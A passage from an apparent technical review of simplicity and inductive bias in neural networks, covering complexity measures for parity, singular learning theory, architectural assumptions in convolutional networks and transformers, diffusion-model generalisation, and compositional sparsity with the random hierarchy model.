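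New activations also helped on many of 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Plain ReLU networks often do worse than decision trees on such data, and the new activations closed the gap. For addition modulo 27, the search found a wave-like activation that let a small network learn about ten times as fast as it did with ReLU. Across 22 such arithmetic tasks, a single shared activation raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. All these networks were simple, so the results may not carry over to the largest current designs.

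### Measures that disagree about parity

So far, the different measures of simplicity have mostly agreed. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlated with the size of its smallest logical expression and with two measures of sensitivity to input changes. But all these comparisons used functions that random networks produce. Targets on which the measures conflict, such as parity, are better for telling the measures apart.

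The table compares three functions of 20 binary inputs. Parity outputs 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, the second function copies the first input, and the third is a typical function chosen at random from all 2^(2²⁰) possibilities.

| Measure | First input | Parity | Typical function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Fourier degree | 1 | 20 | about 10 |
| Sensitivity: single-input changes that alter the output | 1 | 20 | about 10 |
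| Terms in the shortest "or of ands" | 1 | 524,288 | fewer than parity |
| Lempel–Ziv phrases | 3 | about 40 | about 50,000 |
| AND, OR and NOT gates | 0 | at most 76 | more than 30,000 |

Fourier degree is the version of frequency for yes-or-no inputs. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of the parities of different groups of inputs, and each parity's degree is the size of its group. The parity of all 20 inputs has the highest possible degree. It also has the highest possible sensitivity, because changing any one input changes its output.

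An "or of ands" is a formula such as "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and x₃)". For parity, each bracket has to include all 20 inputs, because a bracket that left one out would cover two cases that differ only in that input and so have opposite outputs. The formula therefore needs a separate bracket for each of the 2¹⁹ cases with output 1, which is the most that any function of 20 inputs needs.

Parity is more complex than a random function by these three measures, but simpler by the measures in the last two rows. Its output string is 0110100110010110…, in which each block is followed by the same block with 0s and 1s swapped, and every doubling of its length adds only about two Lempel–Ziv phrases. This depends on listing the inputs in numerical order; if we shuffled them, the string would look random. A circuit can compute parity by combining the inputs one at a time, with four gates for each of 19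 steps. A random function almost certainly needs more than 30,000 gates, because there are too few circuits of that size to compute more than a tiny fraction of all functions.

Rank and weight norm depend on the network. A ReLU network can first compute s, the number of inputs equal to 1, and then parity as

ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − …,

with 20 hidden units in all. Every unit looks at the same sum, so the first layer's table of weights has rank one, the lowest possible for any function that is not constant. The weights are also fairly small. But Mingard's thesis studies a network with discrete weights in which the smallest weight norm that can express a function corresponds to its shortest "or of ands". In that network, parity needs the largest norm of all.

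Another measure of simplicity is entropy. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) defines a function's entropy as −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs with output 1. Entropy is the same for parity and for the function that returns the first input bit, because both have p = 1/2 and so the maximum entropy of 1.

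The evidence suggests that parity is complex for ordinary networks. The tangent kernels of fully connected networks need hundreds of millions of examples to learn 31-input parity. Mingard's discrete networks can learn functions with a short "or of ands" but not those that need a long one. Networks learn modular addition, a close relative of parity, slowly with ReLU and much faster with a wave-like activation. On these targets, simplicity for networks depends on frequency or sensitivity rather than program length. This is compatible with the bound on P(f), which allows functions with short programs to be rare, but it conflicts with any simple claim that networks prefer the functions with the shortest programs.

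### Circuit size

Nevertheless, Jacot (2025) argues in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* that training approximately minimises circuit size. His result concerns ResNets (networks with residual connections) and functions with continuous outputs, which a circuit can only approximate. Let C(f, ε) be the smallest number of gates that approximates f to within an error ε, and suppose it grows no faster than ε^(−γ) as ε shrinks. A larger γ means the function is harder to compute accurately. If γ is below 2, the average of very many easy functions can be much harder to compute than any one of them. Jacot proves that this stops happening when γ is above 2, because the size measure for a sum of functions is then at most a constant times the sum of their measures, however many functions there are.

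The threshold is 2 because of random sampling. The average of very many functions can be approximated to an error of ε by averaging about 1/ε² of them, picked at random. Jacot's construction uses many crude circuits and only a few precise ones. When γ is above 2, the precise circuits require so much computation that the extra crude ones add little to the total. He infers from the test errors of language models that they are far above the threshold.

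This makes the set of functions with small circuits approximately convex, and convex problems are the ones gradient descent can reliably solve. Without this convexity, no known method for finding the smallest circuit that fits some data is much better than trying every circuit.

Jacot then links circuits to weights. His simplest measure of a ResNet's complexity is

R = Σᵢ |θᵢ| × (size of ∂f/∂θᵢ),

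where θᵢ is a weight and ∂f/∂θᵢ is the effect of changing it on the output. A large weight that barely affects the output adds little. Heuristically, one can delete all but about R²/ε² of the connections at random, rescale the rest and keep the error near ε. A small R therefore implies a small circuit. For the rigorous proof he uses a more complicated measure and shows that, for functions that are not too jumpy, a small circuit also implies a ResNet with low complexity. Going from a circuit to a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so minimising the measure guarantees only a circuit no larger than the square of the best one.

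For parity, squaring the number of gates makes a large difference. There are few enough circuits with 76 gates that a learner that always found the smallest circuit that fit its examples would need at most about 8,000 of the roughly one million possible examples to get its error below 10%. If it could find only circuits of up to 76² = 5,776 gates, the same calculation would give an upper bound larger than the number of possible inputs. Jacot suggests that the gap may be much smaller for functions composed of smooth steps.

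Nobody has shown that gradient descent minimises R, which is the larger gap in the argument. Jacot names such a proof as a future goal, and says it will need a measure that is both convex and easy to differentiate. His theorem describes what a ResNet with low complexity would compute, but it doesn't show that training finds such a network.

### Singular learning theory

*Singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures simplicity by the shape of the loss around a solution. It concerns a Bayesian learner that starts with a prior over the weights and updates it on n examples. Take a region of weights around a solution with average training loss L, where the loss on an example is minus the log of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The learner's final probability for the region is proportional to e^(−F), where F, the *free energy*,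 is approximately

F = nL + λ log n.

The number λ, called the *learning coefficient*, describes how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. The volume with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With one weight w between −1 and 1 and a loss of w², 1% of the values of w have a loss below 0.0001, and λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, which is much flatter near zero, 10% of them do, and λ = 1/4. After n examples, the learner can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n, which leaves a volume of about n^(−λ). The term λ log n is minus the logarithm of this volume.

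For an ordinary bowl-shaped loss with d weights, λ = d/2, so 2λ works as an effective number of parameters. Neural networks have a lower λ because their solutions are often *degenerate*, meaning that some changes to the weights barely affect the loss. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value. A function that needs only a few units leaves many weights free, which is also why narrow teachers took up so much of the weight space in the guess-and-check theorems.

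A more degenerate solution can have lower free energy than one that fits the data better. Suppose one solution has L = 0.01 and λ = 10, and another fits perfectly but has λ = 50. The first has the lower free energy until 0.01n exceeds 40 log n, at about 43,000 examples. Beyond that, the more complex solution has the lower free energy.

These results are about Bayesian learners, but real training does not sample weights in proportion to e^(−F). It follows one path from one starting point and may stop in a region that a Bayesian learner would almost never choose. Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which real training and Bayesian sampling found functions with similar probabilities on many datasets and network designs. In his thesis, Mingard reports that this agreement holds for wide networks and examines where it fails, which is where feature learning begins. The formula also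 assumes that n grows while the network stays the same size, but many networks have more weights than training examples.

Researchers can now estimate λ near a trained solution. Lau and colleagues (2023) add noise to the weights while holding them close to the solution, and measure how far the loss rises on average. Their estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the true values are known. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate while training two small transformers and found distinct periods of change, which coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour. Urdshals and colleagues (2025) found that the estimate correlated closely with how far one can compress Pythia language models, a family of openly available networks of different sizes.

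These measurements make λ a promising measure of a *trained* network's complexity. But λ depends on the network as well as the function, and nobody can yet say in general which photographs or texts have labels that a network can fit with a small λ. Until someone can, a preference for low λ is not an assumption about the world.

The other measures have a similar problem in large networks. Researchers can list the possible functions for seven inputs, but they can't do this for a language model, and most measures agree on the functions they observe. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a frequency-based measure because earlier ones for image networks relied on controlled data. Even a better measure may capture only part of the preference. On SVHN, Teney and colleagues found that networks with different activation functions had the same complexity but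 different accuracy, so something besides complexity must have determined which function they learned.

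## How much of the bias is built into the architecture?

A network's *architecture* is its wiring, meaning which units feed into which and which connections share a weight. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, are wired with two assumptions about images, which can greatly reduce the number of examples they need. But the wiring explains only part of the bias, because networks without one or both of these assumptions can do about as well with enough data, and quite different designs sometimes produce almost the same outputs.

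### What each design assumes

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. A first layer that computes 64 features at each of the 1,024 pixel positions has 65,536 outputs, and its number of weights depends on how those outputs are connected to the inputs.

| First layer | Weights per output | Total weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: every output depends on every input | 3,072 | 201 million |
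| Local: each output depends on a 3 × 3 patch | 27 | 1.8 million |
| Convolutional: local, with the same weights at every position | 27, shared | 1,728 |

A plain multilayer network assumes nothing about how pixels are arranged. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, the network would learn just as well on average, because its random starting weights are drawn from the same distribution for every pixel.

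Local connections encode the assumption that nearby pixels are the most informative about each other. Deeper layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so their units depend on larger areas of the image. Weight sharing cuts the number of weights by a further factor of 1,024, the number of positions, and encodes the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. If the image shifts by one pixel, the layer's outputs also shift by one pixel, except at the edges. This property is called *translation equivariance*. Without sharing, a network trained only on cats in the left half of the picture would have to learn separately what a cat looks like on the right.

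A *transformer* cuts the image into patches, or a text into word fragments, and turns each into a list of numbers xᵢ. Its attention layers then mix information between any two positions:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ / √d).

Here Q, K and V are tables of weights, d is the number of entries in Qxᵢ, and the aᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each i. How much position i draws on position j depends on what is at the two positions, not on how far apart they are. Rearranging the inputs rearranges the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else, so engineers add information about position to each xᵢ.

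Transformers therefore drop locality but keep weight sharing, since they use the same Q, K and V at every position. With 64 numbers per position, an attention layer has 16,384 weights, including a fourth table applied to the result, while a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output features has 36,864. People often describe transformers as less structured than convolutional networks, which is true of which positions can interact but not of how many weights are free.

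### What the assumptions are worth

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024) proves that both locality and weight sharing reduce the data needed for one task. Each image has k patches of d numbers, and its label depends on a signal that can appear in any one patch. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a convolutional network trained by gradient descent needs at most k + d examples, while a local network without weight sharing needs at least kd and a fully connected network at least k²d. For 64 patches of 48 numbers, these bounds are 112, about 3,000 and about 197,000.

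Locality and weight sharing may not be equally important. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) analysed very wide convolutional networks, which behave like kernel methods. When the target is a sum of functions that each depend on a small patch, how fast the error falls with more data depends on the size of the patches, not the size of the whole image. In this analysis, locality improves the rate, while weight sharing only reduces the error by a constant factor.

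Convolutional wiring is useful even without a training set. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) builds on an earlier discovery that fitting an untrained convolutional network to a single noisy photograph can clean it up. Gradient descent fits the smooth structure well before it fits the noise, so stopping early leaves most of the noise out.

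### Less structured networks catch up

In 2020 Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues applied an almost unmodified transformer to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. When they trained it on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. When they first trained it on 300 million images, it reached 88.55% on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same 300 million images with about four times as much computation. Touvron and colleagues soon showed that a transformer trained only on ImageNet could compete with convolutional networks if the training included heavily altered copies of the images. Training on shifted and cropped copies is another way to supply an assumption, because it teaches the network that shifting and cropping do not change the label.

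Plain networks have caught up less. In Zhang and colleagues' 2016 experiments, they got only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images right. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) first trained much larger ones on millions of other images and reached 95%, but their networks reached only 58% on ImageNet, even with corrected labels.

The early comparisons also gave vision transformers, the newer design, advantages in scale and tuning. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about four billion images with various compute budgets. After further training on ImageNet, these networks about matched published transformers with comparable budgets, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy. At this scale, building locality into the architecture seems neither to help nor to hurt much.

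One reading of this history is that scale replaces built-in bias, because a network with enough data can learn what engineers used to wire in. Taken literally, this conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem, since learning locality from data already requires a preference for functions that extend the observed pattern to new images. The other reading is that different architectures share a deeper bias, and convolutional wiring is only a shortcut to what the others also tend to find. Simon and colleagues list common inductive biases among the regularities that a theory of deep learning should explain. Accuracy scores are weak evidence of a shared bias, since two networks can both be right 90% of the time for different reasons. Comparing their outputs in detail is more informative.

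### The ideal denoiser only memorises

Image generators allow such a comparison. A *diffusion model* is trained to remove noise from images. To create a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. If no more randomness is added, the starting noise determines the picture.

For a finite set of training images, we can write down the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss. Given a noisy image z with noise of standard deviation σ, it outputs a weighted average of the training images, in which image x has a weight proportional to

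exp(−‖z − x‖² / 2σ²).

Suppose two training images are at squared distances of 100 and 110 from z. When σ = 5, their weights are 55% and 45%. When σ = 1, they are 99.3% and 0.7%. As the noise decreases, one image's weight approaches 100%, and the process ends at an exact copy of that image.

A diffusion model that creates new images must therefore have failed to minimise its training loss. In classification, many functions fit the training data, and the bias determines which one the network learns. Here only one function is optimal, so the bias lies in how the trained network differs from it. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) reports that trained denoisers differ substantially from the optimal one, but in similar ways.

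### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, calculated the best denoiser that obeys the two convolutional assumptions, locality and translation equivariance. Under locality, each pixel is a weighted average over the training images, with weights that depend only on how well the small patch around it matches the corresponding patch of each image. Under translation equivariance, the denoiser also compares the patch with patches from every other location. Distant parts of the picture can then resemble different training images, producing a mosaic.

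Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. With 3 × 3 patches, each pixel of a finished picture must have the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes satisfy this rule if every stripe is at least two pixels wide. On a 32 × 32 grid whose edges wrap around, the rule allows about 4.9 million pictures with vertical stripes and a great many others.

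Kamb and Ganguli then ran both their formula and trained networks from the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. An r² of 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives medians over 100 pictures.

| Network and training images | Patches from any location | Patches from the same location | Ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| UNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
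| ResNet, faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| UNet, faces (CelebA) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| UNet with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The UNet is another convolutional design, with layers that work at several scales. For the purely convolutional networks, the formula predicts individual new pictures well without training any weights of its own. Most of the improvement over the ideal denoiser comes from locality. The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Near the end of the process, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so the calculation includes no count of the legs. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) extends the approach to networks that reconstruct images from blurred or incomplete measurements.

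This is the closest anyone has come to stating the bias of a realistic network that learns its own features. But the formula requires the patch size at each noise level, which Kamb and Ganguli cannot predict in advance and had to estimate from the trained networks. The patch shrinks from a large part of the image at the start of generation to 3 × 3 pixels at the end. The tests also used only small images. When the network has attention, agreement drops to 0.77, and the network often seems to produce a coherent object where the formula predicts a mosaic.

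### Is the locality learned?

The UNet's results are evidence against the view that the architecture imposes locality. Its deeper layers take input from the whole image, but it still relies on small patches. It also seems to use absolute position on the face photographs, where eyes and mouths are always in about the same place, but not on CIFAR-10.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the locality comes from correlations between pixels in the training images. They compare networks with the *Wiener filter*, the best denoiser that only takes weighted sums of pixels. Along a direction in which the images have variance γ, this filter multiplies the noisy image's deviation from the average image by γ/(γ + σ²). This factor has the same form as a kernel's learnability, λ/(λ + κ).

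An example with two pixels shows why the filter is local. Suppose each pixel has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. When the noise variance is 1, the filter estimates a pixel as 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. When the noise variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the correlation were zero, the neighbour's weight would be zero. In photographs, correlation generally decreases with distance, so the filter relies mostly on nearby pixels, and on fewer of them as the noise decreases. This matches the shrinking patches that Kamb and Ganguli measured, although the filter has no convolutional architecture.

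The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Lukoianov and colleagues changed the pixel statistics of the training images too slightly for anyone to notice. Despite its convolutional architecture, the trained network came to depend on distant pixels in whatever pattern they had chosen.

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, retested the formulas against NCSN++, a stronger network that includes attention. On CIFAR-10, Kamb and Ganguli's formula had an r² of 0.66, Lukoianov and colleagues' formula 0.69 and the plain Wiener filter 0.72, though Lukoianov and colleagues' formula beat the Wiener filter on squared error. The ideal denoiser had an r² of −0.14, worse than predicting a uniform average. Niedoba and colleagues raised the best r² to 0.76 by tuning the patch weights to imitate a trained network and adding synthetic images. A second trained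 network with a different design scored 0.93, so the two networks have much in common that no formula yet captures. Niedoba and colleagues also note that transformers produce similar outputs, although attention layers impose neither locality nor translation equivariance.

These findings suggest a bias shared across architectures rather than one specific to convolutional wiring. But the statistics of the data cannot be the whole explanation, because the ideal denoiser uses the same images and is not local. The Wiener filter is local because it is restricted to weighted sums, so it depends only on the images' average and correlations. If trained networks resemble it, they must also rely more on these simple statistics than on the details that identify individual training images, and the source of that bias is still unexplained.

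Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, give further evidence that such a bias exists. They trained two networks to remove noise from separate sets of face photographs. When the sets were small, each network reproduced its own training images, but with 100,000 photographs each, the two produced nearly identical new faces from the same noise, even though they shared no training images. The networks suppressed noise in a set of wave-like patterns that follow the contours of each image. The researchers also trained networks on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better. These networks still used the wave-like patterns and removed less noise than was possible, so in this case the preference did not come from the data. All the networks were convolutional, however, so the experiments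 do not show whether transformers have the same preference.

### Possible and impossible languages

Researchers have asked whether transformers learn human languages more easily than artificial ones that no human community could plausibly speak. Noam Chomsky and others had claimed that language models learn both equally well, which would mean that the models' bias has little to do with language.

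Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered English text, for example by shuffling the words of each sentence, reversing them, or putting a verb's ending four words after the verb, and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently, as measured by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each next word. Random shuffling makes any text less predictable, so higher perplexity there is weak evidence of bias. The fairer tests use fixed, reversible rules, and GPT-2 did worse on those as well.

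Later studies disagree about how general this is. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang and colleagues used 12 languages and found that GPT-2 mostly, but not perfectly, separated real languages from their altered versions. Its perplexity did not separate word orders that occur in human languages from those that do not, although another test of generalisation did. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv and colleagues tried more languages and alterations and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and altered versions equally easily.

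A preference for locality could explain some of the positive results. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025), Someya and colleagues measured how well the last few words of a text predict the next one. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, had more trouble with languages in which recent words were less informative. Shuffling and delayed verb endings weaken these short-range clues. Attention can reach distant words as directly as near ones, so this preference doesn't obviously follow from the transformer's architecture. The preference is also much less specific than a bias towards human grammar.

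### Do different networks learn the same representation?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even when one network is trained on images and another on text. They compared how vision models represent pictures with how language models represent the captions, and found that better language models agreed more closely with vision models. They suggested that one possible cause is a simplicity bias shared by large networks.

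*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the trend came from how researchers measured similarity. Some common measures compare the whole arrangement of points in two representations, and these scores rise with the number of units per layer even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a good match by luck is more likely. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so both effects tend to raise their scores.

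To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which picture, recomputed the best match many times, and counted only similarity above the level that chance rarely exceeds. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. With linear CKA, a standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a measure based only on which items are each other's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

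Even this agreement is limited. Huh and colleagues' best score between vision and language models was about 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Chance would give about 0.01. Agreement about neighbours is also weak evidence for a shared bias, because the data could produce it. Any network that can tell cats from dogs, in pictures or in captions, is likely to place one cat near another, whatever its architecture's inductive biases.

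## Does deep learning assume that data are composed of parts?

A face has eyes, a nose and a mouth, and a sentence has phrases made of words. Kosoy and others suspect that this kind of structure makes photographs and text learnable. Some special structure is necessary, because a learner that assumed only smoothness would need more examples than anyone could collect. In one well-studied model, a learner needs far fewer examples when the data are made of parts, but only if the small parts already give some information about the answer.

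### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose the target is a function of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner assumes only that the output never changes by more than the largest change in any one of those numbers. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 everywhere, the learner needs, for every possible input, a training example that differs from it by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. To see why, suppose all the training outputs are 0 and some input differs from every example by at least t in some coordinate. The true output there could be t or −t, so any prediction could be wrong by at least t.

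Each example covers a cube with sides of 0.2, so covering the whole space takes at least 5ᵈ examples. That is 25 examples for two inputs, about 10 million for ten, and about 10²¹⁴⁷ for the 3,072 inputs of a 32 × 32 colour image. This exponential growth is called the *curse of dimensionality*.

A smoother target is easier to learn, and it can be approximated with a smaller network. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, state that a network needs about ε^(−d/s) weights to approximate any function with d inputs and s bounded derivatives to within ε, and that no reasonable method can do better for all such functions. But with thousands of inputs, smoothness helps much only if s is in the hundreds or thousands.

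### Low-dimensional data

Photographs occupy only part of the space of possible pixel values. The *intrinsic dimension* of a dataset is the number of independent ways in which it varies. For example, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) uses 698 images of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary, so the images should lie on a three-dimensional surface. If the intrinsic dimension is small, a learner needs examples only along the surface where the data lie.

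Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, doubling the radius around an image takes in about 2ᵈ times as many neighbours, so d can be estimated from how the neighbours are spaced. The estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values each. To check the method, they used an image generator controlled by 128 numbers, let only 10 of them vary, and got estimates of around 10.

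Pope and colleagues also showed that intrinsic dimension affects learning. Networks needed more examples to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated images as the number of free controls used to generate them rose from 16 to 128. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels across made little difference. Networks also generally needed more examples on real datasets with higher intrinsic dimension, but some learning curves crossed, and Pope and colleagues concluded that other features of the data matter too.

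The estimates are uncertain. Eight methods in the 2025 survey gave values from 3.5 to 25.7 for the sculpted face, and from 7.9 to 84.7 for the same 6,742 images of a handwritten 1. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites newer estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and reports that an earlier nearest-neighbour method severely underestimates the dimension. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) says that real data may not satisfy any single bound on their dimension.

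Even the low estimates of dimension are too high for this explanation to work by itself. With 26 dimensions, 5ᵈ is about 10¹⁸, and with 43 it is about 10³⁰, whereas ImageNet has 1.3 million training images. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, argue that the target would need an unrealistic number of bounded derivatives to make up the difference. They also point out that kernel methods can exploit low dimension and smoothness too, so these properties cannot explain why deep networks often do much better than kernels. Assuming that the target depends on only a few directions in the input doesn't explain why depth helps either, because networks with one hidden layer can already exploit that.

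### Functions built from small functions

A function of d inputs is *compositionally sparse* if one can build it from simpler functions, each with at most a fixed number of inputs, and the number of simpler functions grows no faster than a polynomial in d. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two results, using seven functions of two inputs each.

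A deep network can approximate each small function separately. If a small function v has d_v inputs and s_v bounded derivatives, the whole network needs a number of weights of order

Σᵥ ε^(−d_v/s_v), compared with ε^(−d/s) for a network with one hidden layer,

where s is the smallest of the s_v. In the example, with ε = 0.1 and one bounded derivative per function, this is 7 × 10² = 700 weights instead of 10⁸, ignoring constant factors. With 1,024 inputs combined in the same way, it is about 100,000 instead of 10¹⁰²⁴. An error in an early function affects the later ones, but the limits on their slopes stop it from growing too much.

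This result, which Mhaskar and Poggio proved in 2016, applies to a network whose connections match the way the target is built. Poggio and Fraser add a theorem that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. Efficiently means in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in d, and a function with continuous inputs must also have a bounded slope. The theorem holds because one can turn any such calculation into a circuit with a polynomial number of gates, each with only a few inputs, and the gates are the small functions. So for each efficiently computable function, there is a deep network of manageable size that can approximate it.

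### Too many functions qualify

This theorem's main weakness as an explanation of learning is that it applies to all efficiently computable functions, so compositional sparsity hardly separates the tasks that networks can learn from those they cannot. The parity of 31 inputs can be computed with only 30 functions of two inputs each, yet a kernel would need hundreds of millions of examples to learn it. Decrypting a message with a fixed secret key is also quick, but good ciphers are designed so that nobody can learn to do it from examples. The definition also does not constrain functions of images of one fixed size, because "polynomial in d" limits only how the number of component functions grows as d increases.

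The assumption rules out almost all functions of many inputs, since they take far too many gates to compute. But the theorem is about what a network can represent, and there may be no practical way to find the right circuit. Poggio and Fraser acknowledge that it is an open question whether training can find a suitable decomposition.

Poggio and his co-authors accept the objection in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025). They cite a 1986 result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all small circuits from examples. They argue that compositional sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but doesn't guarantee efficient learning, and that practical problems must have some further property that makes them learnable.

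Real targets may belong to an easier subclass. With inputs of +1 or −1, the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is a *staircase*, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new input. A learner can detect the effect of x₁ first, then find x₁x₂, then x₁x₂x₃. The function x₁x₂x₃ alone can't be learned in these steps, because its output is unrelated to any one or two of its inputs. Theorists have proved that a form of gradient descent learns staircase functions in polynomial time on specially designed networks.

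Another possibility is that the training data contain the intermediate steps. If each example of parity also listed the running parity after every input, the learner would only have to learn one rule with four cases. Danhofer and colleagues show that any efficiently computable function is learnable if there are training examples for each of the small functions it is composed of. They suggest that ordinary text contains many such steps, and conjecture that this is why language models reason better when they write out their steps before answering.

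This may well be part of the explanation for language models. It helps less with image classifiers, because a typical training photograph is labeled "cat", with no labels for the ears or whiskers. That leaves open how a network could discover the parts from the final label alone.

### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues invented a family of tasks for studying this. Their *random hierarchy model* generates data from the top down. Take a version with eight classes, three levels and eight symbols at each level:

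1. Choose one of the eight classes.
2. Replace the class with a pair of symbols. Each class has eight interchangeable pairs, and any of them will do.
3. Replace each of the two symbols with a pair from the next level down, again choosing from eight interchangeable pairs for each symbol. There are now four symbols.
4. Do the same once more. The resulting eight symbols are the input, and the learner has to predict the class.

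The researchers draw the rules at random and then keep them fixed. No pair can come from two different symbols, so the input always determines the class. The researchers call interchangeable pairs *synonyms*. If the inputs were photographs, the class might be "portrait", the symbols below it a face and a background, and the ones below those an eye or a mouth.

Generating an input involves one choice of pair at the top level, two at the middle level and four at the bottom. With eight classes and eight options for each of the seven choices, there are 8 × 8⁷ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The target is compositionally sparse because someone who knew the rules could work backwards, replacing each pair with the symbol it came from, until only the class was left.

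It has none of the other properties that might make learning easy. In this version every string of eight symbols is a possible input, so the data don't lie on a low-dimensional surface. Changing one symbol can change the class, so the target isn't smooth. The class also depends on all eight symbols.

### How many examples a deep network needs

Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about n_c × mᴸ examples, where n_c is the number of classes, m is the number of synonyms for each symbol and L is the number of levels. For the task above, that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or about one in every 4,096 possible inputs.

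The derivation considers the first pair of symbols in the input. Synonyms, which are pairs that come from the same higher-level symbol, occur equally often within a class, because nothing higher in the hierarchy affects which one appears. Pairs that come from different symbols usually have different frequencies, because the rules are random. So a learner can identify synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs with each class, as long as it has enough data for these differences to exceed the sampling noise.

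We can estimate the size of these differences by considering one class. There are mᴸ = 512 ways to make the three choices that lead from the class down to the first pair. These routes end at mv = 64 different pairs, so each pair has mᴸ/(mv) = 8 routes on average. If the routes fall roughly at random, the number for a given pair varies by about √8. The signal is the size of this variation relative to the average, which is about 1/√8, or 35%.

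Now suppose the learner has P examples. On average, P/(n_c·m·v) = P/512 of them have a given class and a given first pair. A count of that size has a relative sampling error of about 1/√(P/512). The noise is as small as the signal when

P/(n_c·m·v) = mᴸ/(m·v), which gives P = n_c·mᴸ.

In the example, the learner needs to see each of the 512 combinations about eight times. Once it has found the synonyms at the bottom level, it can replace each pair with a single symbol. This leaves the same task with one level fewer, which needs only an eighth as many examples, so the bottom level determines the total.

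| Levels | Length of input | Possible inputs | Examples needed (n_c × mᴸ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 32,768 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 262,144 |

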